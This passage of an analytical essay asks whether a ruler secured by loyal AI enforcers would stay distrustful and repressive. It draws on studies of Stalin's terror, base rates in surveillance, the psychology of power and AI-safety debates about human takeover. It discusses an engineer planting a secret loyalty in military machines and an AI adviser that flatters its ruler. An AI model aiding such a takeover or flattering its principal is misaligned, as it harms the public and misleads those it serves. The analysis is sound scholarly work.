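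|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | Nobody challenges him, and he does nothing |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He does nothing, and his opponents challenge him |
| Harsh | 90% | 43% | 10% | He calls out the forces |

Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu lost the gamble in the middle row. In 1968, tens of thousands of Romanians had cheered him in the same Bucharest square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and in 1989 he seems to have expected another friendly crowd.

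AI enforcers would put a ruler in the bottom row, at a cost close to zero. He would know less about his popularity than a milder ruler but would be much safer. In the model, a moderately repressive ruler does better if he holds a managed election that he might lose, because a win convinces his opponents that he may really be popular. With these numbers, the election raises his chance of survival from 57% to 71%. A ruler who can send drones at almost no cost doesn't need that election, so he gives up one of his few ways of learning what people think.

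### Stalin's quotas

Acting without knowing who his enemies are is far worse for the public when a ruler kills people. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) used Soviet archives to study why Stalin had so many harmless people shot. In their model, a ruler loses power if enemies make up more than a certain share of the population. He knows how many enemies there are but not who they are. His secret police label each person an enemy or not, and each label is correct with probability *ρ*. He kills or imprisons people labelled enemies until few enough real enemies remain.

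Suppose a share *α* of the population are enemies, the ruler can survive a share *θ*, and a share *s* of the people labeled as enemies really are enemies. He then removes a fraction (*α* − *θ*)/(*s* − *θ*) of the population. If 10% are enemies, he can survive 5%, and the police never make mistakes, he removes 5.3% of the population, all of them enemies. If the police are right 90% of the time, he removes 11%, and half of the victims are innocent. If they are right 70% of the time, he removes 32%, and about four in five are innocent. Worse information leads to more killing, as long as the ruler doesn't mind killing innocent people.

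Stalin evidently accepted false accusations, since he told citizens to report anything suspicious even if they were right only 5% of the time. According to *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), an earlier version of the study, a secret police order of July 1937 set regional quotas that added up to about 76,000 executions and 193,000 prison sentences. Regional officials asked for higher quotas. By the time Stalin stopped the operation in November 1938, the police had executed almost 387,000 people under this order and imprisoned about 381,000. Campaigns against national minorities led to roughly another 250,000 executions.

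The police had about 500,000 informants by then, but Gregory and colleagues argue that their information was worse than in 1930. Stalin's target in 1930 was the kulaks, the better-off peasants, whom officials could recognise by their land and livestock. The Politburo complained when officials took poorer peasants by mistake. In 1937 he was looking for hidden disloyalty, which had no such visible signs. The police relied on denunciations, many of them self-serving, and on torture, which led prisoners to name friends and casual acquaintances. One prisoner's confession in Novosibirsk implicated five more people. A local office that didn't pursue new names risked being accused of conspiracy itself. Interrogators would therefore have kept finding conspirators whether or not there were any, and Stalin may have taken their results as proof that his enemies were multiplying.

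Gregory and colleagues admit that three campaigns in one country can't test their model, and that it ignores the new enemies a ruler makes by killing people's relatives. They also rate the information behind the campaigns against minorities as excellent, because passports recorded nationality. That rating is generous, since a passport could show that a man was a Pole but not whether he was a spy, and the police didn't always get even the nationality right. According to their own footnote, only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the Perm region in the operation against Germans were German. Better identification wouldn't have saved people Stalin had already decided to treat as enemies.

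### One plotter in a hundred alarms

Suppose the ruler has a good AI system instead of informants and torture. His country has 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are plotting against him, and the system is right 99% of the time about both plotters and innocent people. It flags 99 of the plotters, but also 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the people it flags are guilty, compared with the 5% Stalin was willing to accept.

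The ruler can't use the number of alarms to judge whether there is a plot, either. In a completely loyal country the system would flag about 10,000 people, and chance could easily move that figure by 100 in either direction. He sees 10,098 alarms, which is consistent with having no enemies. If he treated everyone flagged as a plotter, he would think he had about a hundred times as many enemies as he really has.

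When the system clears someone, the chance that they are a plotter falls from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. But on average, one plotter will still be among the people cleared.

Making the system more or less suspicious can't reduce missed plotters and false alarms at the same time. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the calibration dilemma. A lower threshold for suspicion catches more plotters but angers more innocent people, while a higher one lets more plotters through. They expect governments to swing between the two, which they call "threshold whiplash".

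Their main example is China's Health Code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and kept people with a red code at home or out of public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Protests against the lockdowns spread nationwide that November, with people holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government abruptly dropped most restrictions, then detained or pressured some of the protesters.

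The swing was real, but the case is imperfect evidence for the dilemma. Officials apparently gave the depositors red codes on purpose, so those codes weren't false alarms. Many protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves, which people would have hated even if every code had been accurate. The Henan case better supports the claim that a ruler who relies on local officials can't trust his own system's data about the people in it.

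### Learning from people who keep quiet

AI also has to learn from examples of what disloyal people say, and repression makes those examples scarce. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, found that AI censorship in China becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during crises, a problem he originally called the digital dictator's dilemma. Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

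A reader of Farrell's article recalled an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost. A ruler whose power was guaranteed worldwide would have no comparable place where people still spoke freely. He could keep old records of free speech, but they would slowly go out of date.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) is more doubtful than Farrell about foreign data, because people inside China use coded language that rarely appears on Western platforms. Law writes that after microphones caught Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality in September 2025, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about it, and the message never arrived. But human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases, and nobody had trained censors to look for the blank paper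 that protesters held up in 2022.

Yang's experiment tested whether AI could recognise forbidden posts, which is a different task from finding a plot. General-purpose language models have also improved greatly since 2023 and are trained on large amounts of uncensored writing, so they may be better at recognising puns they have never seen. People who stay silent are a harder problem, because even a perfect model would have no text of theirs to analyse.

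AI can help a ruler keep control without revealing what people think. The MIT economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found, according to ScienceBlog's summary, that parts of China with more unrest went on to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that this helped to entrench the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of somebody the police already suspect, but they doubt that it is good at finding unknown enemies among millions of people.

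### Advisers who dare not know too much

A ruler also needs someone to interpret all this information, and he may have good reasons to pick somebody bad at it. In Egorov and Sonin's (2026) model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a ruler can't tell whether he is in danger, but an adviser can, with an accuracy that depends on his ability. If the adviser expects to do well under the opposition, he can say there is no danger and let the ruler fall. A clever adviser knows when this will work, but a mediocre one is too unsure to risk it.

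Repression makes a ruler care more about loyalty. Whoever replaces a repressive ruler has more reason to kill him, since he would be dangerous if he returned to power. With more to lose, the ruler prefers loyal but mediocre advisers, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin point out that Putin has given high-level posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They say he ignored military and foreign policy experts who didn't fully support invading Ukraine, though they describe the evidence on how he decided to invade as anecdotal.

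An AI adviser has no job to look forward to under the opposition, so a ruler who trusted its loyalty would not have to give up competence. But it might still flatter him. Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering. A ruler's private adviser could be much worse, since only his reactions would count and his engineers might be afraid to correct it. It might also repeat his own propaganda to him. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that censorship and propaganda can influence AI through its training data, even in democracies.

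Engineers could instead reward the adviser for accurate predictions. This would work well for harvests and battles, whose results everyone eventually sees, but badly for warnings about disloyalty. If the adviser says that a general is planning a coup and the ruler has him shot, nobody will find out whether the warning was right.

### How far AI could remove the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true only if accuracy stays the same, and a better system with more data on each person could be far more accurate.

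| System | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Right 99.99% of the time | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent systems, each right 99% of the time, that must agree | 98 | 100 | 49% |

The last row depends on the two systems making unrelated mistakes. But both might mistake a man for a plotter if he keeps a second phone and lies about his evenings to hide an affair.

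It also helps to watch fewer people. If each of fifty insiders has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a system that is right 99% of the time is correct in about half of its alarms. Under partial automation, watching insiders may be the most useful thing AI surveillance can do for a ruler, because they are his main danger. But other officials would still control much of the data and could tamper with it, as they apparently did in Henan. Under either guarantee, machines could collect the data themselves.

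The researcher Steven Feldstein argues that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents. An AI informant has no career to protect and wouldn't denounce a neighbour to get his apartment. But AI only partly solves the problem while human officials supply its data. It would help much more under a one-country guarantee, although a foreign intelligence service might plant false evidence to turn the ruler against his best engineers. Under a worldwide guarantee, the main remaining doubt would be whether the AI itself was loyal.

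A ruler might also stop caring what people think. Under partial automation that would be dangerous, since he still needs soldiers and officials to obey him. Under either guarantee, he can ignore the public and survive. Iran's government came close to this in January 2026, when its street cameras failed to prevent protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. The government needed men who were willing to shoot, whereas a ruler with loyal machines would not need them.

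The ruler would still worry about the few people who could reach him, such as his doctor, his cook and his children. Even very accurate surveillance of them might not calm him. A system that could read people's feelings from their faces and private conversations might show that half his household wished him dead. Many people have wished a relative or an employer dead without acting on it, so the ruler would have to work out which members of his household might act.

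A ruler whose power was guaranteed worldwide would also get false alarms long after the real plots had stopped. If resistance became so hopeless that only one person in a million still tried it, a system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag about a hundred innocent people in that million, and it would flag about as many if nobody resisted at all.

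## Would a ruler's distrust fade once the danger had gone?

If a ruler's suspicion was a response to danger, it should ease after years without plots or AI failures, much as a soldier's alertness usually eases when he comes home from a war. But some soldiers keep scanning rooftops long afterwards. If suspicion is part of the ruler's character, or a habit he learned while rising to power, loyal AI enforcers might only change whom he suspects.

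### The case that safety would improve him

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that secure power would make most rulers better people. He thinks the corruption usually blamed on power comes from the struggle over it. Every past ruler could lose his position, and many risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they did. Herd imagines a ruler who has nothing to defend himself against because he has no rivals and commands a loyal superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. He expects this ruler to behave better and, over decades or centuries, to become a better person, so that secure power "purifies" him.

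The argument holds only if most people wish others more good than harm, and if circumstances shape how people act and eventually what they are like. Generosity must also require little sacrifice, which Herd thinks it would if the AI did all the work. The ruler must be willing to hear the truth from his AI and to keep revising his opinions. Herd doubts that many people would choose to make their present opinions permanent.

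Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%. The main danger he sees is a ruler with more sadism than empathy. He guesses that this describes about 1% of people, but that the figure could be as high as 10% among likely rulers because such people seek power. He calls his guesses unreliable and says he found almost no careful analysis of the question. He warns that the early years could be bad, and he would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better.

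In Herd's account, people are shaped by their circumstances as they *perceive* them. A ruler who is perfectly safe but believes that his engineers are plotting against him would be affected as if he lived among enemies. The argument therefore assumes that the ruler already feels secure, and it gives little reason to think that an anxious ruler would come to feel that way. It also applies only to a worldwide guarantee, since Herd expects several rulers with rival AIs to bring out the worst in one another.

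In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, blames Putin's worst acts on the need to keep power. He also argues that reaching the top of an autocracy selects mostly for competence and only a little for evil. He guesses that Putin is worse than about nine people in ten, and puts the chance that Putin enjoys torture for its own sake at roughly 3%.

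This supports Herd less than it seems to, because Habryka is asking what Putin would want after long reflection with the help of a well-behaved AI. A ruler who has only just taken command of his robots has not yet done that reflecting. Habryka also accepts, in replies to readers, that most worlds in which Putin gained total power would probably go much less sensibly than in this scenario.

### What the critics replied

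One critic told Herd that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives hurts, and a ruler with every comfort could avoid whatever hurt him. The critic compared him to a three-year-old who gets anything he asks for and never faces a difficulty he didn't choose. This is a good objection to the hope that a safe ruler would grow wiser. It has much less bearing on distrust, since a lazy and contented ruler isn't looking for traitors.

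Another critic observed that many people are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler whom nobody could hurt might fear contempt instead. Herd agreed that this was a real concern but thought it would be far less stressful than expecting to be tortured after a coup. He also thought the AI would tell the ruler that the easiest way to be well thought of is to treat people well. The ruler could instead order the AI to make everyone admire him, but then he would have no more reason than Nero had to believe the applause.

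A second reader of Habryka's essay supported the complaint that some people enjoy terrorising others. The reader described acquaintances who liked crushing other people's wills and boasted about it. Several had won scholarships for their "leadership potential". But people can bully for pleasure without being afraid of anyone, so these examples are mainly a reason to expect cruelty even from a ruler who is not frightened.

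In the reply most relevant to distrust, one reader asked why harsh behaviour that began as a means to power wouldn't become something the ruler valued for itself. Another argued that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup, so he couldn't have been the same capable politician without it. On this view, a ruler's suspicion is a skill he has practised for decades. Habryka answered the first reader that people get bored of things, and that reflection tends to weaken attachments they picked up by accident. Neither side offered much evidence.

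### What power does to trust

Psychologists have tested part of this question. *Why leaders punish* (2015), by Marlon Mooijman and three colleagues, reports nine studies. Participants came from the United States, the Netherlands and elsewhere in Western Europe, according to Rice Business' *The Surprising Link Between Authority and Distrust*. Universiteit Leiden's *Power causes distrust* (2016) describes an experiment in which students recalled feeling powerful or powerless and then chose a punishment for plagiarism.

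Across the nine studies, power made people more distrustful, and that distrust made them favour punishments meant to deter others, such as naming offenders in public or setting mandatory minimum sentences. Power did not make them any keener to give offenders what they deserved.

Mooijman's doctoral thesis, *On the determinants and consequences of punishment goals* (2016), describes three more experiments designed to find the reason. In the first, every student led four workers who reported their own scores in a word puzzle and could earn more by lying. Some leaders controlled €17.50 of the workers' pay and others €2.50.

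In the second experiment, students watched a group whose members could take chips from a shared pool or leave them to double in value for everybody. Some of the students could redistribute the chips afterwards. In the third, every student could redistribute the chips, but the experimenters told half of them that this power might pass to someone else at random and the rest that it could not.

The table gives effect sizes (*d*), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

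| Comparison | Students | Rise in distrust (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Much power against little | 97 | 0.46 |
| Power against none, among students who wanted power | 45 | 0.76 |
| Power against none, among students who did not | 102 | 0.01 |
| Insecure power against secure power | 62 | 0.53 |

Power raised distrust only in students who had said beforehand that they cared about having it, and making their power secure lowered distrust. Both results fit the idea that powerful people are suspicious because they fear losing what they have.

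These experiments are small, and each of the three main results would have arisen by chance about 2% to 4% of the time if there were no real effect, so other researchers might well find weaker effects. The thesis gives 174 participants for the second experiment, but the counts add up to 147. The third experiment had no powerless group, so it can't show whether security removes all of the extra distrust or only some.

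In the third experiment, Mooijman also asked the students to rate how unstable their position seemed, from 1 to 7. Those whose power could change hands averaged 5.71. Those told that it could not averaged 5.16, so they still found their position fairly unstable. Mooijman doesn't dwell on this result. Perhaps the students didn't believe the experimenters, or perhaps the questions measured the feeling badly. But if a neutral experimenter's assurance barely made students feel more secure when almost nothing was at stake, an assurance from his chief engineer might not comfort a ruler much.

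In *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust*, Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues (2019) also found, across three experiments and a field study, that holding an unstable position of power made people less trusting because they worried about losing it. Leaders who felt secure were less suspicious, according to Rice Business.

Evidence that doesn't rely on self-report points the same way. In *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, researchers paired people as chief designer and assistant, and told some pairs that the roles might change. Unstable power pushed the chiefs towards a pattern that psychologists associate with threat, in which the heart pumps less blood and the blood vessels resist its flow more. Assistants who might be promoted leaned towards the opposite pattern, which is associated with rising to a challenge.

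Real managers resemble the students. Feenstra, Stoker and Walter (2022) report in *Power and leadership* that leaders who think they may lose power are more stressed, distrust their employees and keep them out of important decisions. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019) found in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, which covers two field studies and an experiment, that leaders who feared losing power acted more selfishly, especially in competitive workplaces. In the field studies, the selfish behaviour could have caused the fear, since selfish managers have good reason to fear for their jobs.

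Jon Maner and Nicole Mead tested how leaders guard their position in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010). In most of the situations they set up, leaders did what was good for the group. But leaders who liked dominating others, and whose position was insecure, withheld useful information and shut out the group's most skilled member. They stopped when their group was competing against another. The rivalry seems to have made able colleagues worth the risk, although a ruler whose machines did all the work wouldn't need them even against a rival.

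One kind of distrust doesn't seem to depend on insecurity. *How Power Corrupts Relationships* (Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky, 2012) found that people with more power tended to think that others did them favours for selfish reasons, which made them less grateful and less trusting. This cynicism is partly accurate, because people have more reason to flatter the powerful. It should get worse if a ruler's power is guaranteed worldwide, since everyone alive would need something from him. But a ruler can think his friends are after his money without fearing that they will kill him.

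Gaining power can also increase trust. Gold (2019) reports research by Sebastien Brion, Ruo Mo and Robert Lount in which people trusted others more as their own power grew and less as it declined. Their study followed changes in power, whereas Mooijman mostly compared people who had power with people who didn't, so both findings could be right. A ruler whose AI made him stronger every year might become more trusting, then turn suspicious at the first setback.

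### From students to dictators

The people in these experiments had held power for a few minutes, and the worst that could happen was that a stranger would hand out some chips instead. A dictator may have held power for decades and may die if he loses it, so insecurity probably affects him much more. He is also more like the students who wanted power than the ones who didn't care about it.

The bigger difficulty is that every experiment compares one group of people with another. The experiments show that secure people are less distrustful than insecure ones, but Herd's argument depends on insecure people becoming less distrustful once they are safe. Nobody has taken someone whose life has been in danger for years, made him safe, and measured how much he trusts people five years later.

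How suspicious a ruler remains could therefore depend a great deal on how he gained power. Someone who spent twenty years outmanoeuvring generals has had time to learn suspicion. Forethought's Dr Reeves, who plants a secret loyalty in the army's machines and takes over all at once, has never had to survive a coup attempt. If suspicion is mostly a learned habit, Reeves should be the calmer ruler, unless the ease of his own coup makes him fear that another engineer could do the same to him.

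### Who becomes a ruler

Rulers are not a random sample of people. *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, 2020) compared experts' ratings of 14 autocrats with ratings of 143 other leaders who had competed in elections. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and less emotionally stable, and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the traits psychologists call the "dark triad".

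Low emotional stability is the worrying trait because it means being prone to anxiety and quick to see threats. But the experts knew what these men had done, and someone who has read about a leader jailing journalists is likely to call him disagreeable, whatever he is like at home. The ratings also don't show whether a leader is anxious by temperament or because of his job, and they cover only fourteen men.

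Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* says people willing to seize the world are more likely than others to have dark triad traits. As a counterargument, it notes that such people often treat others badly because they benefit from it. They would benefit less once they had cemented their power and had everything they wanted, though vengefulness and sadism would remain.

Trusting rulers are also more likely to be overthrown. Julius Caesar dismissed his Spanish bodyguard not long before senators stabbed him to death. If trusting rulers fall early, those who survive to acquire AI enforcers will tend to be suspicious, even if power did not make any of them more so.

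Robert Robins, a political scientist, and Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, wrote about extreme distrust in *Political Paranoia* (1997). They treat paranoia as an exaggeration of the suspicion a politician needs when surrounded by real plots. A paranoid leader also creates enemies by attacking harmless people. Loyal machines could break that cycle, because the people he had frightened could no longer act against him. But they wouldn't help a ruler who imagined enemies when he had none.

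### Stalin's last years

By 1948 Stalin had won a world war, the Great Terror was ten years behind him, and none of his lieutenants could hope to overthrow him, but he still distrusted them. In 1949 the police arrested Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran economic planning, and Alexei Kuznetsov, a senior party secretary, and both were shot the next year. Also in 1949, Stalin removed Vyacheslav Molotov as foreign minister, weeks after the police had arrested Molotov's wife. In October 1952 he denounced Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan in front of the party's Central Committee.

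He then turned on the people who looked after him. In late 1952 the police arrested his physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, and Nikolai Vlasik, who had headed his bodyguard for many years. In January 1953 *Pravda* accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders.

Many people who knew Stalin thought his suspicion was an illness. Nikita Khrushchev said so in his 1956 speech against him, and in his memoirs recalled Stalin once saying he trusted nobody, not even himself. Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's crimes, so he had an interest in blaming them on Stalin's mind. But Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors called to Stalin's deathbed, also wondered whether the diseased arteries found in his brain at autopsy had affected his character and judgment.

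Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, who worked from Soviet archives, found a political logic in Stalin's behaviour instead. In *Cold Peace* (2004) they describe an ageing leader who kept his lieutenants divided and off balance so that none could become a rival. He humiliated Molotov and Mikoyan but didn't kill them, and he executed no one in his inner circle after 1950. This is close to Sudduth's explanation of why dictators purge people who are weak now but might not be later.

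If Stalin was calculating, loyal AI enforcers would have made most of this unnecessary, because his lieutenants could never have become dangerous, but if he was ill, he would have found somebody else to suspect.

The campaign against the doctors fits both readings. In 1948 a Kremlin cardiologist, Lidia Timashuk, complained that senior doctors were missing a heart attack in Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest colleagues. Zhdanov died days later, and the doctors had misdiagnosed him. Stalin's suspicion started from a real mistake, but he inferred a murder conspiracy from it. Vinogradov had also advised Stalin to rest, which a leader worried about his succession might take as a suggestion that he step down.

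Calculation doesn't explain as well why Stalin made himself less safe. After his stroke on 1 March 1953, his guards waited for hours before they dared enter his room, and doctors didn't reach him until the next morning. His physician was in prison. Perhaps nobody could have saved him, but a man concerned only with survival would hardly have put himself in that position.

Stalin is still an imperfect test, because he was in danger even without a rival at home. The United States had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with him in 1948 and stayed in power. Stalin was also about seventy, and everyone around him knew it. His last years show that having no rivals at home doesn't calm every ruler, but not how he would have behaved with no foreign enemies and no prospect of dying.

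Stalin remained suspicious in these years, but he shot far fewer people than in 1937–38, when he was still making himself secure. These years also don't support a remark by a reader of Habryka's essay that Stalin became much more brutal once nothing restrained him.

### Rulers who were born safe

Herd also looked for hereditary rulers who had lived without much pressure, and thought that about half of them had ruled well. He thought the rest had fallen under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected everyone else.

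This was an informal impression, and he didn't list the rulers or define ruling well. Another participant pointed out that the good king with wicked advisers is an old story that people had reasons to tell whether or not it was true. It let kings shift blame to their advisers and let peasants complain without seeming to rebel. Few hereditary rulers were free from danger either, since subjects deposed some of even the safest monarchs in Kokkonen and Sundell's study.

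Hereditary rulers also come closer than Stalin does to showing what power does to an ordinary temperament, because they got their position by birth, although they usually had a strange upbringing. Herd's impression is that the bad half trusted their courtiers too much. The Wanli emperor of Ming China stopped attending most court business for about three decades and left many official posts empty, which suggests he wasn't watching everyone closely. If Herd is even roughly right, rulers who have always been safe tend towards complacency rather than fear. But a ruler who had spent half his life in danger might not become like them.

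### How quickly suspicion could fade

Some rulers kept their old fears after their position changed. When the Ottoman sultan Murad IV died in 1640, his brother Ibrahim had spent years confined in the palace while Murad had their other brothers killed. Ibrahim thought the news that he was now sultan was a trick, and he wouldn't come out until he had seen Murad's body.

Precautions can keep such fears alive. A ruler who has his food tasted every day and is never poisoned may think the taster is the reason. Therapists who treat anxiety call such precautions "safety behaviours" and ask patients to give them up, so that they learn nothing terrible happens without them. A ruler is unlikely to try this, and under partial automation it would be unwise.

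In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning asked people to decide whether to trust strangers in a game played for money. Most people underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. People who were told how a stranger had behaved only if they had trusted him stayed cynical, because they never found out about the honest strangers they had turned away. Those who were told how every stranger had behaved became less cynical.

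AI surveillance could give a ruler this fuller feedback. He could see that the general he passed over complained but took no action. But surveillance also produces false alarms, and each one might revive his fears. Suppose an alarm returns his suspicion to its full level of 100, and in a year without one it falls by a fixed share *f*. If the yearly chance of an alarm is *a*, his long-run average suspicion is 100*a*/(1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)).

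| Suspicion lost in a quiet year | Alarm in 1% of years | Alarm in 10% of years | Alarm in 50% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18 | 67 |
| 20% | 5 | 36 | 83 |
| 5% | 17 | 69 | 95 |

The numbers are invented, but in this example the frequency of alarms matters more than temperament. A ruler who calms down slowly and hears an alarm once a century ends up far less suspicious than an easy-going one who hears an alarm every other year. The formula also leaves out that a suspicious ruler will probably order his system to flag more people, which brings more alarms and keeps him suspicious. To escape this cycle, he would have to let the AI decide which alarms were worth his attention, and he would do that only if he already trusted it.

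Herd thinks an unhappy ruler could ask his AI how to become happy. The AI might be an excellent therapist, with unlimited time and a complete record of his fears that never came true. But a ruler who distrusts his AI would realize that a disloyal one would also tell him to worry less. He could see a human therapist instead, but that person would know his weaknesses better than anyone else.

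## Would an insecure ruler go on repressing, and whom?

A ruler could stay frightened for life and still leave most of his subjects alone, so we need separate evidence that fear leads to repression. In *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment*, Carey cites what political scientists call the Law of Coercive Responsiveness, which holds that governments respond to threats to the status quo with repression. Carey adds that the law doesn't explain how a government chooses among several possible targets. For a ruler with AI enforcers, whom he represses may be a more important question than whether he does, because his remaining enemies could be a few people he sees every day.

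The law is also hard to observe where governments repress people before they protest. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad studied protest and repression in African provinces and American states. Because rain keeps people at home whatever the police are doing, they used rainfall to isolate the effect of protest on repression. Where governments repressed people in advance, protests had no significant effect on how harshly those governments responded afterwards. Counting only the crackdowns that follow protests therefore misses the repression that frightened rulers carry out beforehand.

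### Fearing colleagues and fearing crowds

A dictator's secret police have to control the public without overthrowing him. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that no single design does both well. Rulers who mainly fear a coup split their security forces into rival agencies and recruit from a narrow group they trust, while those who mainly fear an uprising build one agency that recruits widely so that it can gather information across society. Rulers usually choose based on which threat looks greater when they take power.

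The public suffers more under rival agencies, even though the ruler set them up to protect himself from his colleagues. Such agencies gather and share information badly, so they can't pick out the few people organising against him. Greitens adds that they give their officers material and social reasons to escalate violence, presumably because the agencies compete for the ruler's favour and the officers care little about people outside their own group.

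Chile fits this account. It had competing agencies from 1973 to 1977 and a single coordinated one after that, and its violence was worst in the early years. Ferdinand Marcos kept several overlapping agencies in the Philippines, and state violence there grew over the course of his rule. Greitens tests the theory on only a handful of countries, mostly in East Asia, but the differences in violence it tries to explain are large. Brazil's military government killed about 18 people a year, while Argentina's killed about 1,280 a year in a country with roughly a quarter of the population.

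Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, studied how leaders in 162 countries respond to dangers that may never materialise. They estimated the risk of a revolution and the risk of a coup in each country and year from factors such as the leader's health, his time in office and the state of the economy. They then checked whether he went on to change the size of his "winning coalition", the group whose support he needs to stay in power.

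Leaders tended to loosen their rule when a revolution was the greater danger and to tighten it when a coup was. The coalition grew by about 1.4% of the scale when the estimated chance of a revolution rose by ten percentage points, and shrank by nearly 4% when the estimated chance of a coup rose by the same amount. The estimated chances predicted changes at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did.

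The study estimates how secure leaders are, not how secure they feel, so it assumes that leaders see roughly the same danger as the researchers. It also doesn't measure violence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculate coalition size from the independence of opposition parties and election monitors, the barriers to forming a party, and how closed the succession is. So when a leader who fears his generals "tightens", ordinary people may lose parties they could have voted for, even if the police never arrest or hurt them.

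In both accounts, the public fares better when the ruler fears the public than when he fears his colleagues. Loyal AI enforcers would remove his fear of crowds but not his fear of insiders, though neither mechanism would then work in the same way. Because an AI surveillance system would have no officers who might stage a coup, he could run a single system that covered everyone, which by Greitens's reasoning should make the violence more selective. But he would also have no need to win over the public with concessions.

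He might lose another reason to tolerate opposition. Branislav Slantchev and Kelly Matush argue that some rulers deliberately let an opposition grow because it frightens their supporters into defending the regime. A ruler defended by machines doesn't need frightened supporters. His subjects might therefore face less violence than people did under rulers who feared coups, but have fewer political rights than under rulers who feared mass uprisings.

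### Ordinary people and a ruler who fears only insiders

Under partial automation, the old reasons for repressing the public remain. If the guarantee covers only one country, crowds are harmless, but a foreign government could recruit almost anyone to photograph a data centre or smuggle in equipment. The general public couldn't hurt a ruler with a worldwide guarantee. He would have to worry only about his heirs, the custodians of his machines, other people close to him, and the AI itself.

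Even so, fear of insiders can spread to outsiders. Stalin's suspicion of a few Kremlin doctors grew into a campaign in which Jewish doctors far from the Kremlin lost their jobs. A ruler who caught one engineer tampering with the machines might likewise turn on engineers in general, or on people from the culprit's home region. He might also keep his engineers loyal by holding their families hostage, which would harm people who had no access to the machines.

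A calmer ruler could still decide that nobody should learn enough to tamper with his machines. He could close computing departments, ban private research on AI and read the letters of anyone who had studied it. This would restrict millions of people without necessarily injuring any of them. If AI systems did all the maintenance, he would have fewer people to restrict, and he might then forbid the subject altogether because he no longer needed human experts.

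Fear of the AI gives a ruler less reason to harm the public. He might even want people on his side against it, though he could hardly arm them without weakening the guarantee of his power. But his distrust could still hurt ordinary people, because he would rely less on the AI to identify who was harmless.

### Repression as a precaution

So far this suggests that a fearful ruler would be harsh to a few dozen people and have little reason to trouble anyone else. The main counterargument is that AI could make repression so easy that even a faint suspicion would be reason enough for a ruler to use it.

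Governments often act against people who have done nothing yet, to reduce the risk that opposition groups will threaten their power. Dragu and Lupu call this preventive repression in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2020). It includes identifying, watching and tracking possible opponents before they can organise. Dragu and Przeworski argue in *Preventive Repression* (2018) that it is the main way dictators hold on to power.

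Repression normally depends on security agencies, which cause the ruler problems. In Dragu and Przeworski's model, agents can use their position to demand a larger share of the benefits of power, or they can take bribes. The ruler is more likely to survive if agents can't take bribes, because corruption distracts them from preventing threats. Loyal AI enforcers would neither demand a larger share nor take bribes, and they would work without salaries. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) already describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

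Suppose a ruler wants only to minimize his expected losses. He loses *C* if he represses and *L* if a threat succeeds. If the threat has probability *p* of succeeding and repression would remove it completely, he represses whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. When *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 10, he represses if *p* exceeds 1%. If AI cuts *C* to 0.1, he represses if *p* exceeds 0.01%.

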